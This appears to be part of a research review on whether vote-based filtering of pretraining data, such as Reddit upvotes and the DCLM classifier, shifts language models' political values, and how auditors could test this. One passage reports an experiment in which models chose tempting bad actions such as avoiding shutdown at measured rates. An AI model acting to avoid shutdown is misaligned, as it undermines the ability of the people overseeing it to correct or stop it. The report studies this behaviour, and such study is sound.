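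Ceron and colleagues also had a language model judge whether documents supported or opposed eight kinds of policy. On 200 test documents, its precision averaged 0.77 and its recall 0.88. Their counts give the following shares for the left-leaning position, leaving out documents that took no side:

| Left-leaning position | RefinedWeb | OLMo 2 pretraining | OLMo 2 fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a larger welfare state | 68% | 77% | 92% |
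| For an open foreign policy | 61% | 62% | 86% |
| For more environmental protection | 79% | 80% | 97% |
| For a liberal society | 76% | 79% | 97% |
| Against tougher law and order | 57% | 58% | 69% |
| Against free-market policies | 74% | 76% | 71% |
| Against budget cuts | 71% | 78% | 77% |
| Against restrictions on migration | 54% | 59% | 84% |

OLMo 2's pretraining data lean further left than RefinedWeb on all eight issues, though only the gaps on welfare and budget cuts are large. So the two corpora filtered with closely related classifiers fall on opposite sides of RefinedWeb, which didn't go through such a classifier. The measures differ, since this table counts positions on issues and the earlier one counts whole documents. Still, the classifier's effect doesn't seem strong enough to show up regardless of what else the developers do.

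Dolma 3 differs from RefinedWeb in many other ways. Only 76% of its tokens come from ordinary web pages, while 14% come from academic PDFs and 7% from code. Its web pages run to the end of 2024, by which time people were arguing about different things than when Penedo and colleagues built RefinedWeb. The Olmo 3 team also controlled each topic's share, repeated the best-scoring pages and trained its classifier partly on chatbot conversations. Any of these differences could have moved the ratio from 2.27 to 1.77. The Pile differs from both corpora in age and sources, so its higher ratio isn't good evidence that votes push a corpus to the left either.

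Ceron and colleagues conclude that filtering and curation have only a limited effect on a corpus's overall politics. They call the Pile and RefinedWeb the least curated of their corpora. That description is a little odd for the Pile, since popularity signals helped select about 41% of it by weight. Their conclusion fits the data, but confirming it would require filtering the same pages with and without votes.

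### Whether models agree with their corpora

To measure the models' stances on the eight issues, Ceron and colleagues used 239 policy statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries. These websites help people find the party closest to their opinions. The researchers gave the models each statement 2,160 times. Each comparison between a model and a corpus sets the model's average stance on each issue against the average stance of the documents, which gives eight pairs of numbers.

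The correlation averaged 0.88 over seven comparisons. It was 0.92 for the Olmo 3 base model and Dolma 3, and 0.88 for the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon2-11B and RefinedWeb. For Pythia-12B, which EleutherAI trained on the Pile, it was 0.66. With only eight issues, that result isn't statistically significant, and the plausible range is −0.09 to 0.93. Ceron and colleagues attribute the weak result to Pythia's many invalid answers. Votes had a larger role in the Pile than in the other corpora, so the evidence is weakest for the corpus most relevant to vote filtering.

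A correlation also doesn't measure how strong a model's opinions are. It is high when the model leans furthest on the same issues as its corpus. For example, a model twice as partisan as its corpus on every issue would have a perfect correlation of 1.

A bigger problem is that the corpora are so similar. Their stances correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, and those of RefinedWeb and the Pile at 0.997. A model would therefore agree fairly well with a corpus it had never seen. If a model's correlation with its own corpus is $r_1$ and that corpus's correlation with another is $r_2$, the model's correlation with the other corpus must be at least

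$$r_1 r_2 - \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

Falcon2's stances correlate with RefinedWeb's at $r_1 = 0.88$, and RefinedWeb's correlate with Dolma 3's at 0.956. Falcon2's stances must therefore correlate with Dolma 3's at between 0.70 and 0.98. To show that models pick up what is distinctive about their own corpora, researchers would have to find that each model matches its own corpus better than the others. Eight issues are probably too few to show this.

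Falcon2 can't serve as a Reddit-free comparison either. *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (Malartic, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reports that Reddit conversations made up 6% of the first and longest stage of training. English pages from RefinedWeb made up 69%, and the rest included books, code and web pages in ten other languages. In the last stage, the developers used a proprietary mixture. Comparing Falcon2 with Olmo 3 therefore can't isolate the effect of a vote-derived classifier, even with perfect measurements of both models' opinions.

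One would expect these correlations if models took on their corpora's politics, but the correlations would look much the same if nearly all large English corpora leaned the same way and something else produced the models' answers. Ceron and colleagues caution that their results don't show that changing the data would change the model.

### Experiments that change the text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) collected left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and Reddit, making six corpora of about the same size. They removed posts that a classifier labeled hateful. They then continued pretraining GPT-2, which predicts the next word, and RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, on each corpus separately.

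The team measured the models' politics with the 62 statements of the political compass test, a popular online questionnaire. It gives a social score and an economic score, each from −10 to 10, with higher numbers further to the right. For RoBERTa, they compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "disagree" in a blank after each statement. GPT-2 wrote responses, which another model classified.

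Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left, and right-leaning text moved them to the right. The largest change came from left-leaning subreddits, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most other changes were small. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.61, while news text changed them by 0.64 and 0.90. Training RoBERTa on more text and for more passes didn't move it towards either extreme.

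This is good evidence that the politics of training text can change a model's politics, and that Reddit text can do so more than news on social questions. A vote filter would probably have a smaller effect, however. Feng and colleagues chose text by the politics of whole communities or outlets, so each partisan corpus was close to one-sided, whereas a vote filter might turn an even split into 60/40. The partisan text was also the last text the models trained on before the test. Even under these conditions, most shifts were only a point or two on a 20-point scale.

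Filters can also change a model in ways their makers don't expect. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models on versions of the Pile and of C4, a corpus of cleaned web pages, with quality and toxicity filters set at various thresholds. Quality filters improved performance on nearly all tasks, even though they left less text to learn from, but they also made the models more likely to produce toxic text. Toxic output also became more likely when the team reversed the quality filter and kept the low-scoring pages, so a single scale from bad to good pages can't explain the effect.

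When Longpre and colleagues filtered training text for toxicity, the models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognising toxicity. The researchers didn't measure political or moral opinions, and their filters didn't use votes. But their results give reason not to guess a model's values from a filter's name. For example, a vote filter that slightly favours polite comments wouldn't necessarily produce a politer model.

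In 2026, Tice and colleagues ran an experiment much closer to the one needed to test vote filtering. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and varied only the text about AI. For one model, a blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and the team replaced them with others from the same corpus. Two more models were trained on the normal text plus about 1% synthetic documents showing AI systems behaving either well or badly in difficult situations.

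The team then gave each model scenarios in which an AI assistant had to choose between an acceptable action and a tempting bad one, such as avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the same situations as the first group of questions but not the second. The base models chose the bad action at these rates:

| Training text | Questions covered by the documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
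| Normal | 45% | 40% |
| Without text about AI | 31% | 22% |
| With added examples of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| With added examples of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Removing less than a tenth of the corpus changed the base model's answers by 14 to 18 percentage points, so filtering alone can change a base model's default values. The error bars cover variation in prompt wording but not between training runs, though gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance in a single run.

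Vote filtering may not have an effect this large. The blocklist removed nearly everything on one subject, while a vote threshold removes some text on every subject and leaves plenty of text on each side. The synthetic documents were even more targeted, with about 2,800 for each question they covered. The web text also came from DataComp-LM, so all four models learned from pages that a vote-derived classifier had selected, and comparing the models can't show how that classifier affected them.

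None of these teams trained models that differ only in their vote threshold, and there may be no published experiment that does this. Any claim about how the threshold itself affects a model's values is therefore an inference.

Models trained with and without filtering by vote-derived classifiers already exist. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) released 1,050 models of up to about a billion parameters, trained on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, with three random starting points for each combination. One group of corpora starts from the same mixture of RefinedWeb and other Common Crawl pages. They left one version as it was and used the DataComp-LM classifier to filter others to the top 10% or 20% of pages. For another version, they retrained the classifier on different examples of good text. They also trained models on Dolma with and without its Reddit portion.

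Magnusson and colleagues evaluated these models on ten multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, but there seem to be no published measurements of the models' opinions. Giving the filtered and unfiltered models pairs of opposed statements would test the claim about base models and take fairly little compute. The three starting points would help separate real effects from chance. On most of the tests, the standard deviation of scores between runs on the same corpus could be as high as 2 percentage points, so a difference in opinions of that size between two single models would mean little.

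A comparison of models trained with and without Reddit would be harder to interpret. Removing Reddit removes its informal style, arguments and questions as well as the voters' choices, and any of these could cause a difference between the models.

### Labelling text by its score instead of deleting it

Developers can label text according to its preference score instead of deleting the text that scores low. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work on this approach by Korbak and colleagues (2023), on building human preferences into pretraining. The model learns what kind of text follows each label, so developers can ask for the preferred kind by starting their prompts with its label.

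A developer could label documents by their votes in the same way. In the earlier example, a filter kept 150 of 500 documents for view A and 100 of 500 for view B, a 60/40 split. With labels, the model would train on all 1,000 documents, with "high score" on those 150 and 100 and "low score" on the remaining 350 and 400. If the model learned these proportions exactly, it would express view A 60% of the time after the "high score" label and about 47% of the time after the "low score" label.

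Labelling therefore doesn't remove the voters' influence, since a developer who always asks for high-scoring text gets the same 60/40 split as with the filter. But the developer can now change the lean by changing the label, and anyone with access to the model can compare its output under the two labels to see which opinions the votes favoured. In this example, the model also learns from four times as much text. Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on little toxic text were bad at recognising it, and keeping the disliked text might avoid this problem.

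Whether a model trained on labeled text takes on the values of the filtered corpus depends on how well it distinguishes the labels. Low-scoring text could still influence what the model writes after a "high score" label, especially if scores depend mostly on luck and the two kinds of text hardly differ. Post-training might also weaken the link between a label and the opinions that go with it.

### What survives post-training

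Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3 leaned in the same direction on the policy issues before post-training, after supervised fine-tuning and after preference optimisation. This suggests that pretraining may largely settle a model's politics, although the base model's stances were weaker and weren't statistically significant on two of the eight issues. Ceron and colleagues also note that base models answer less consistently because they are bad at following instructions.

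But the post-training data lean left too. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data have about 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, and its preference data have about 4.5, compared with 1.77 in its pretraining corpus, Dolma 3. Only about 2.5% of the post-training documents are political. The pattern is similar in OLMo 2, where 84% of the fine-tuning documents that take a side on migration oppose restrictions, compared with 59% in pretraining. If the data lean the same way at every stage, it's impossible to tell from a stable lean which stage is responsible. A better test would be to fine-tune a left-leaning base model on right-leaning conversations and measure how much of the original lean remained.

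Bhatia and colleagues tested how far fine-tuning can shift a model's values. They fine-tuned each of four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on two public datasets, WildChat (real conversations with chatbots) and Alpaca (synthetic tasks and responses). They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify five responses to each question.

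Supervised fine-tuning can quickly change which opinions a model expresses, and its effect on the same base model depends on the dataset. Training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral responses about immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca hardly changed the neutral share but raised the share of responses supporting immigration by 15 points.

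A model can keep its value prior even when fine-tuning makes its responses more neutral. Suppose a base model supports a policy in 40% of its responses and opposes it in 20%. If fine-tuning reduces these figures to 10% and 5%, the assistant will seem much more balanced, but it will still be twice as likely to support the policy as to oppose it. A prompt that asks for an opinion could make this lean visible again.

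There is also a mathematical reason why a lean might survive the next step, preference optimisation. Developers usually reward the model for responses people prefer and penalise it for moving too far from where it started. If training found the best balance, the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ would be

$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model at the start of this step, $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two responses that express views A and B, $Z$ cancels:

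$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

If the two responses earn the same reward, a model that favoured A by 60 to 40 still does. But a small difference in reward can reverse that preference. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the response for B earns 0.1 more, the odds of A over B fall to 37% of their former value, and A's share of the two falls from 60% to about 36%.

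Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected responses in standard preference datasets express nearly the same values, so the data provides little signal for changing the model's stance. When they built a dataset in which the two responses differed in values, preference optimisation could change the model's values considerably. They describe the effect of the standard data as minimal, but it depended on the algorithm and was substantial with PPO and SimPO. The share of supportive responses on climate change rose by 1 point with DPO, 20 with PPO and 27 with SimPO.

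The starting point in the formula is the model after supervised fine-tuning, so a lean from pretraining has to survive that stage first, and it doesn't always. Fine-tuning removed most of the preference for particular companies that Graf and colleagues had planted in their base models. Some differences remained when Feng and colleagues fine-tuned their partisan versions of RoBERTa on the same examples of hate speech. The model trained on left-leaning subreddits scored 89.8 for detecting hate speech against Black people, and the one trained on right-leaning subreddits scored 88.0. For hate speech against white people, the scores were 85.1 and 86.9. These gaps are small, and teaching a model to classify posts is quite different from turning it into an assistant.

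The most direct evidence that pretraining can have a lasting effect comes from Tice and colleagues. They gave all four of their models the same post-training, which included 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. After this training, with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had seen extra examples of good AI behaviour in pretraining chose the bad action 9% of the time on the questions its documents covered. The model pretrained on normal text did so 34% of the time.

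However, the model with added examples of bad behaviour, which had done worst as a base model, did better after post-training than the one with normal text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may target bad behaviour more easily when the model has already seen more of it. So a difference in pretraining can still affect the assistant, but in the opposite direction. If a vote filter made a base model slightly more conservative, the assistant wouldn't necessarily be more conservative too.

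Commercial models also show signs of retaining values from their pretraining text, though the evidence is older and less direct. Walker and Timoneda (2024), in *Identifying the sources of ideological bias in GPT models through linguistic variation*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about sensitive political topics in different languages. The answers were more conservative in Polish and more liberal in Swedish, which the researchers attribute to the training text in each language. GPT-4 was more liberal overall, which they attribute to OpenAI's filtering, but the differences between languages remained. If they are right about the causes, later changes made the model more liberal without erasing what it had learned from the text. OpenAI hasn't published the data that would confirm this.

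A base model's values can also reach an assistant through the model that grades its responses. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) tested these graders, which are called reward models or preference models. The researchers had reward models score every token in the vocabulary as a response to a prompt, then used word lists from psychology to see what kinds of words scored highest and lowest. Reward models built on Llama had different value biases from those built on Google's Gemma. The researchers traced these differences to the probabilities that the base models gave to words before any post-training.

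The researchers then trained their own reward models on different base models, controlling for the source and amount of preference data, and the biases appeared again. This shows that base models can leave lasting differences in reward models even when those are trained on the same human preferences. It doesn't show that votes caused any of the biases, because Llama and Gemma differ in far more than their filters. If a company builds its reward model on a base model biased by vote filtering, the reward model could pass some of that bias on to an assistant whose own pretraining text wasn't filtered by votes.

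## How to audit a base model's values for the influence of votes

A test of a base model might show that it leans left on immigration, but not whether votes had anything to do with it. An audit for the influence of votes therefore has to examine the filters and the corpus as well as the model. It takes five steps:

| Step | What the auditor needs | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lineage | Papers, code and dataset descriptions | A list of every vote threshold and vote-derived classifier |
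| 2. Filter test | The classifiers and pairs of matched texts | The pass rate for each opinion, tone or dialect |
| 3. Corpus test | The text from before and after filtering | The share of each opinion before and after |
| 4. Model test | The base model's weights (its internal settings) | The model's lean on each issue |
| 5. Attribution | The training text and, for some methods, the weights | Documents that may lie behind a particular output |

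### Step 1: Lineage

The auditor lists every source of training text and its share of the training weight. For each source, the auditor records the two parts of a filter that Albalak and colleagues distinguish: the score the developer gave each document and the rule for selecting documents based on that score. If the developer took a dataset or classifier from someone else, the auditor does the same for it, and continues back until reaching unfiltered text.

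For OLMo 2, the main entry would be DCLM-Baseline. The classifier that selected its pages was trained partly on upvoted answers from Reddit's ELI5 forum, which an auditor would miss by checking only the dataset's name.

The list should also include how strict each filter was, because GPT-3 and the Pile applied the same rule with different settings, so voters' preferences shaped their data to very different degrees.

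This step fails when developers don't publish their methods, and Albalak and colleagues note that many of the organisations with the most expertise don't. It can also fail when a language model wrote or graded some of the text. Votes may have influenced that model too, but its training data is often secret, in which case the auditor can only mark the entry as unknown.

### Step 2: Filter test

To test a classifier, the auditor writes pairs of texts that match in topic, length and genre but differ in opinion, tone or dialect. Each text should use the words its own side would use. The auditor then scores both texts and applies the developer's actual cut-off. Average scores can mislead, because a filter that keeps the top 10% of pages removes any two pages far below the cut-off, however much their scores differ.

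Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 pairs. In 100 pairs both texts pass, in 60 only the text for view A passes, in 40 only the text for view B passes, and in the rest neither does. The pass rates are 16% and 14%, so the filter multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.14. Only the 100 pairs in which exactly one text passes are evidence of a difference. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would happen by chance about one time in twenty, so this result is borderline.

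*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test for dialect. It compared the scores that 16 filters gave to web pages in African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans use, and to pages in the variety associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters gave the African American Language pages lower scores on average. Five of the 16 filters used reference sets chosen partly by votes, and at least four of those five were among the 13.

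However, the pages weren't matched, and those in African American Language were about a third shorter. Gururangan and colleagues found that GPT-3's filter favors longer texts. A program had also selected the pages by dialect, and it made many mistakes. When native speakers checked pages from another corpus that the program had rated at least 80% likely to be African American Language, they found features of the dialect in fewer than a third. Many of the wrongly labelled pages were lists of search terms and musicians' names, which a filter might reasonably reject as spam. Genre also matters, since 11 of the 16 filters favored transcripts of conversations over song lyrics and tweets in the same dialect.

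Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited toxicity filters and lists of banned words, which don't use votes, but parts of their method would work here. They corrected for the number of groups they compared, because dozens of comparisons will produce a few "significant" differences by chance. They also had two people read 500 sentences, and the readers would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. In an audit of votes, readers could check that the two texts in each pair differ only in the intended way.

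An auditor can't use matched pairs to test a vote threshold, because newly written texts have no votes, and has to examine the corpus directly instead.

### Step 3: Corpus test

The auditor takes a random sample of the text that went into the vote filter and another of the text that came out, labels the opinions in both, and compares each opinion's share of the two samples. The first sample has to come from immediately before the vote filter, because a comparison with the raw web would also include the effects of every earlier filter.

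A language model can do the labelling, as it did for Ceron and colleagues, but people should check a sample first. Two people labelled the same 200 documents for that study. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.89 for environmental protection but only 0.48 for budget cuts. An auditor should therefore trust a measured shift on environmental protection more than one on budget cuts.

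Labelling errors usually make a filter's effect look smaller than it is. If the labeller mistakes one side for the other 15% of the time, a real change from 50/50 to 60/40 looks like a change to 57/43. The errors are harder to correct if they depend on style. For example, a filter that favours calm explanations may leave text whose opinions are harder to spot, so the corpus will seem more neutral after filtering even if the balance of opinion is the same.

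The samples also have to be large because most documents take no position on a given issue. If one in 200 takes a position on migration, a sample of 300,000 yields only 1,500 useful documents.

An auditor can also check for political lean without a classifier, by using web addresses to count the pages from each news outlet. Ceron and colleagues counted articles from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets and found a lean in the same direction as their labels showed. Comparing the counts before and after a vote filter would show whether the filter favours one side's outlets, though not whether it favours particular opinions within them.

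The most common obstacle is that the rejected text is unavailable, because developers publish the corpus they trained on more often than the text they filtered out. Archives of Reddit posts with their scores are useful because they include posts that scored below the threshold.

### Step 4: Model test

Many researchers measure a model's values by giving it a questionnaire. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from Pew's opinion polls with those of different groups of Americans. The study compared models with people, not with training text, so it can't show where the models' opinions came from, although *Assert, don't describe* (2026) cites it as showing that they reflect the demographic skew of the training data.

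Critics of such tests include Röttger and colleagues (2024) and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024). *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) summarizes their warnings that the answers can depend strongly on the order and labels of the options, the wording of the question and whether the model has to choose an option. The political compass test, for example, offers four degrees of agreement and disagreement but no neutral answer (*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, 2025), so even a model with no consistent view gets a position on the chart.

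Some newer results are more reassuring. *AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian attitudes, found that reversing the order of the options changed the average score by only about 0.03, which could be chance. But this is an average over several models, so large shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) replaced direct questions with role-played scenarios and found that eight well-known models expressed a broader range of values more strongly. The answers also became more sensitive to rewording in the later stages of the role-play, so longer conversations don't solve the problem.

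Base models are especially hard to survey, because they continue a questionnaire instead of answering it. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found almost no political bias in base models on average, but the estimate was very uncertain because many of their answers were poor. An average near zero may therefore reflect random answers rather than neutrality.

*Comparing completions.* An auditor who has the weights can avoid the questionnaire and compare how probable the model finds two opposed completions. This always gives a number, even if the model would never produce a usable answer. To correct for how common the words are in general, the auditor subtracts the same comparison after an unrelated opening:

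$$d = \log\frac{P(a|c)}{P(b|c)} - \log\frac{P(a|c_0)}{P(b|c_0)}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two completions, $c$ is an opening about the issue and $c_0$ is an unrelated one. In the hunting example, the model gave "wrong" a probability of 6% and "fine" a probability of 2%. Suppose that after "The answer he gave was" it gives them 3% and 2%. Then $d = \ln 3 - \ln 1.5 \approx 0.69$. This adjustment lowers the odds of "wrong" against "fine" from 3:1 to 2:1, because the model gives "wrong" a higher probability than "fine" even when the opening isn't about hunting.

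When an audit compares the probabilities of whole sentences, the two completions should have the same number of tokens, because a longer sentence is nearly always less probable. Swapping two names within one sentence, as Graf and colleagues did with companies, controls for both length and word frequency, but few moral questions can be phrased that way.

*Paraphrase, negation and order.* An audit needs more than one wording per issue. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) argues that changes that preserve a question's meaning shouldn't drastically change the answer. Ceron and colleagues collected 2,160 answers per statement by combining six versions of the statement, including a negation and one with the opposite meaning, with 12 instructions and 30 repetitions.

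Testing each statement alongside its opposite shows whether a model tends to agree regardless of content. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 70% after a statement and 60% after its opposite. The second figure implies only 40% support for the original statement, so the average is 55%, a much weaker lean than 70%. Negation can also show whether a test measures word association. If "wrong" is as far ahead of "fine" after "Hunting animals for sport is not" as it is after "Hunting animals for sport is", the test is probably measuring how often "hunting" and "wrong" appear together, rather than an opinion.

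Order effects disappear if the prompt doesn't list the options. If it does list them, the auditor should use both orders and average the results. The auditor should also report how many items had a different preferred answer when the wording or order changed, because an average can hide these changes.

A preference between two completions matters little in practice if the model assigns both such low probability that it would almost never write either. As a check, the auditor can let the model freely continue a range of openings, such as the start of a news report, a forum post and a diary entry, and label the opinions in what it writes. This will also show whether the lean appears in only one kind of text.

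### Step 5: Attribution

Attribution tools try to link a model's output to the training documents behind it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that does this for its open models by searching trillions of training tokens. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), the tool looks for the longest stretches of an output that appear word for word in the training text, then ranks the documents that contain them. It uses a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the corpus. Each search step halves the part of the index left to check, so finding a phrase among 4 trillion tokens takes about 42 steps.

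The tool can show that a phrase was in the training text and which documents contained it. If the data is open, the auditor may then be able to find out whether those documents passed a vote filter. But the tool can't show that those documents caused the output, because the same phrase may appear in thousands of others, and the model might have produced it even if the exact wording had never been in the training text.

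Opinions are harder to trace than phrases because people can express the same opinion in many ways. When researchers renamed the variables in computer code, OLMoTrace, which relies on exact matching, did well on 7-token snippets but much worse than a competing method on snippets longer than 15 tokens, because each new name interrupted the match. Paraphrasing an argument against hunting would probably interrupt the match even more.

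Any count of sources also needs a comparison with each source's share of the corpus. If 3% of the documents that match a model's political statements come from Reddit, and Reddit makes up 3% of the corpus, the result isn't evidence that Reddit had any special influence.

Influence functions address a more relevant question, namely how the model would change if a document had been missing from its training. For a training document $z$ among $n$, and an output $q$, the estimated change in the model's loss on $q$ is

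$$\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The loss $L$ is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability. Each $\nabla L$ gives how much the loss on that text would change if each of the model's settings changed slightly, and $H$ describes how the training loss curves as the settings change. If the result is positive, removing the document would make the output less probable. Calculating this exactly takes far too much computation for a large model, so researchers use approximations.

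Those approximations may not be accurate enough to show that votes caused a lean in the model's values. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that a document can get a high influence score because it shares some other feature with the output, such as its format, and that earlier studies of pretraining data didn't check for this. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting the data.

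*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) adds that someone could try several attribution methods and report only the one that supports their claim, so an auditor should choose the method before seeing any results. Attribution is best for finding documents worth reading, but an auditor still has to retrain the model to find out what a filter did.

### A design that isolates the votes

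The following experiment is an illustration. It starts from an archive of Reddit comments and their scores, and the auditor trains small models from scratch on three selections from it:

- **No filter:** a random sample of all the comments.
- **Threshold:** comments with a score of at least 3.
- **Shuffled:** comments that score at least 3 after the auditor has shuffled the scores among comments from the same subreddit and month.

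The shuffled selection contains the same number of comments from each subreddit and month as the threshold selection, but picks them at random. This preserves the mix of communities while removing the effect of a comment's own votes on whether it is selected.

Suppose the archive has two subreddits with 1,000 comments each. In the first, 600 comments support view A, and 300 comments reach the threshold, 200 of which support A. In the second, 300 comments support A, and 100 comments reach the threshold, 20 of which support A. With the shuffled scores, the comments that reach the threshold would on average include 180 for A in the first subreddit and 30 in the second.

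| Selection | Comments for A | Comments for B | Share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 900 | 1,100 | 45% |
| Shuffled | 210 | 190 | 52.5% |
| Threshold | 220 | 180 | 55% |

The threshold raises A's share by 10 points, but 7.5 of those points also appear in the shuffled selection. Those 7.5 points arise because more comments pass the threshold in the first subreddit, so it supplies three quarters of the filtered text. Only the remaining 2.5 points depend on which comments people voted for.

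Those 2.5 points would still include preferences for anything that is correlated with view A, such as longer comments. To remove the effect of length, the auditor could shuffle scores only among comments of similar length. All three selections also need the same number of tokens, because a model might change simply from training on more text.

An auditor can extend the design to classifiers by training one on the threshold selection and another on the shuffled selection. The auditor would then use each classifier to filter the same web pages and train a model on each filtered set.

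*How many test items.* Suppose the auditor counts how often each model prefers the completion for view A. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points near 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each model needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

independent items. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Paraphrases aren't independent. If an auditor writes 20 versions of each of 80 statements and the results for different versions of a statement correlate at 0.5, the 1,600 items carry only as much information as about 150 independent ones.

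Giving all the models the same items can reduce the number of items needed. If two models disagree on only 20% of them, a paired comparison needs about 630 items instead of 1,570.

An audit may need more than one model per selection, because two models trained on the same text from different random starting points (seeds) will also differ. Nobody knows how much opinions would vary between seeds. If the standard deviation were 2 points, as it could be for the test scores of Magnusson and colleagues' models, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and one model per selection wouldn't be enough to tell whether a 5-point gap is real.

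The figure of 1,570 does not account for this variation. About 3,000 independent items and six runs per selection would be enough for an unpaired comparison, which means training 18 models. Each run should use a new shuffle. Detecting a difference of 2.5 points would take four times as many items and four times as many runs.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, ran a similar experiment at a later stage of training. They post-trained three base models on opinions from two groups, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. When the models answered directly, their answers to questions covered by the data were more one-sided than the data itself. Their answers to questions the data didn't cover moved in the same direction, but less.

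This was post-training on survey answers, so pretraining on ordinary comments may work differently. But it suggests that the auditor should test both issues that come up often in the comments and issues that rarely do, because votes may affect the two very differently.

### The lack of a neutral baseline

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) objects to measuring political bias at all, because bias means a deviation from neutrality and political neutrality isn't well defined. A neutral model might give both sides equal probability, match public opinion in some country, or match everything people have written on the subject.

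The choice between these baselines can reverse the direction of the measured bias. Suppose a model favors view A on 58% of items. It leans towards A by 8 points if neutral means 50%, but away from A by 7 points if neutral means matching a country where 65% of people hold that view.

An audit can still report differences between filters. If the threshold model chooses A 58% of the time and the shuffled model 55%, the difference is 3 percentage points whichever baseline is used. Similarly, Ceron and colleagues doubt that a neutral model is possible but want developers to document what is in the data so that others can trace a model's behaviour back to it.

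The auditor can't tell from the results whether a shift in the model's values is good or bad, and the size of the shift depends on which filter the auditor chooses for comparison. The auditor's own views can also influence which issues go into the test, so it helps to publish every test item.

### Who can carry out each step

| Step | Outsiders with open data and weights | Outsiders with weights only | The developer |
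|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage | Mostly | Only what the developer has published | Yes, except for undocumented data from others |
| Filter test | Yes, if the classifier is public | Only for public classifiers known to be in the lineage | Yes |
| Corpus test | Yes, if the rejected text survives | No | Yes, if it kept the rejected text |
| Model test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attribution | Yes | No | Yes |
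| Shuffled-score experiment | Yes, with enough computing power | Only on a public archive, not on the developer's own data | Yes |

Someone with only the weights can find a lean in the model's values but can't tell whether votes caused it. People who can only chat with an assistant can learn even less, because post-training may have changed what the base model learned. For most commercial models, the public therefore depends on what developers disclose.

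### What the EU requires developers to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires them to name the large public datasets they used and list the web domains from which they collected the most text (the top 10%, or fewer for small companies). Companies only have to place the amount of text in one of three bands, the middle of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, and they don't have to give the exact mix of sources.

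The public summary doesn't have to include a vote threshold or a classifier's reference set. The Commission deliberately kept the precise way companies curate their data confidential. The template covers the removal of illegal content, but under it "such measures do not include data selection practices". The closest request is for the "general approach" to selecting text when a company used only part of a large public dataset, and "We used a quality classifier" might satisfy this request.

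Companies have to disclose even less about licensed data. They must say whether they have licensed any from rights holders and whether it was text, images or something else. A company with a licence for Reddit's text could apparently answer "yes" and "text" without naming Reddit.

The summary can still help with the lineage step. If a company lists DCLM-Baseline among its datasets, anyone can look up the classifier that selected its documents. A list of domains can also show that a company collected text from Reddit itself, but not whether it used the vote scores.

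Regulators can learn more than the public. Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires separate technical documentation that covers how the company curated its data, including filtering, and the AI Office can request it. Some open-source models are exempt.

The duty to publish a summary of training content began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four summaries, for SmolLM3, Apertus, Bielik and Bria, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. It found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

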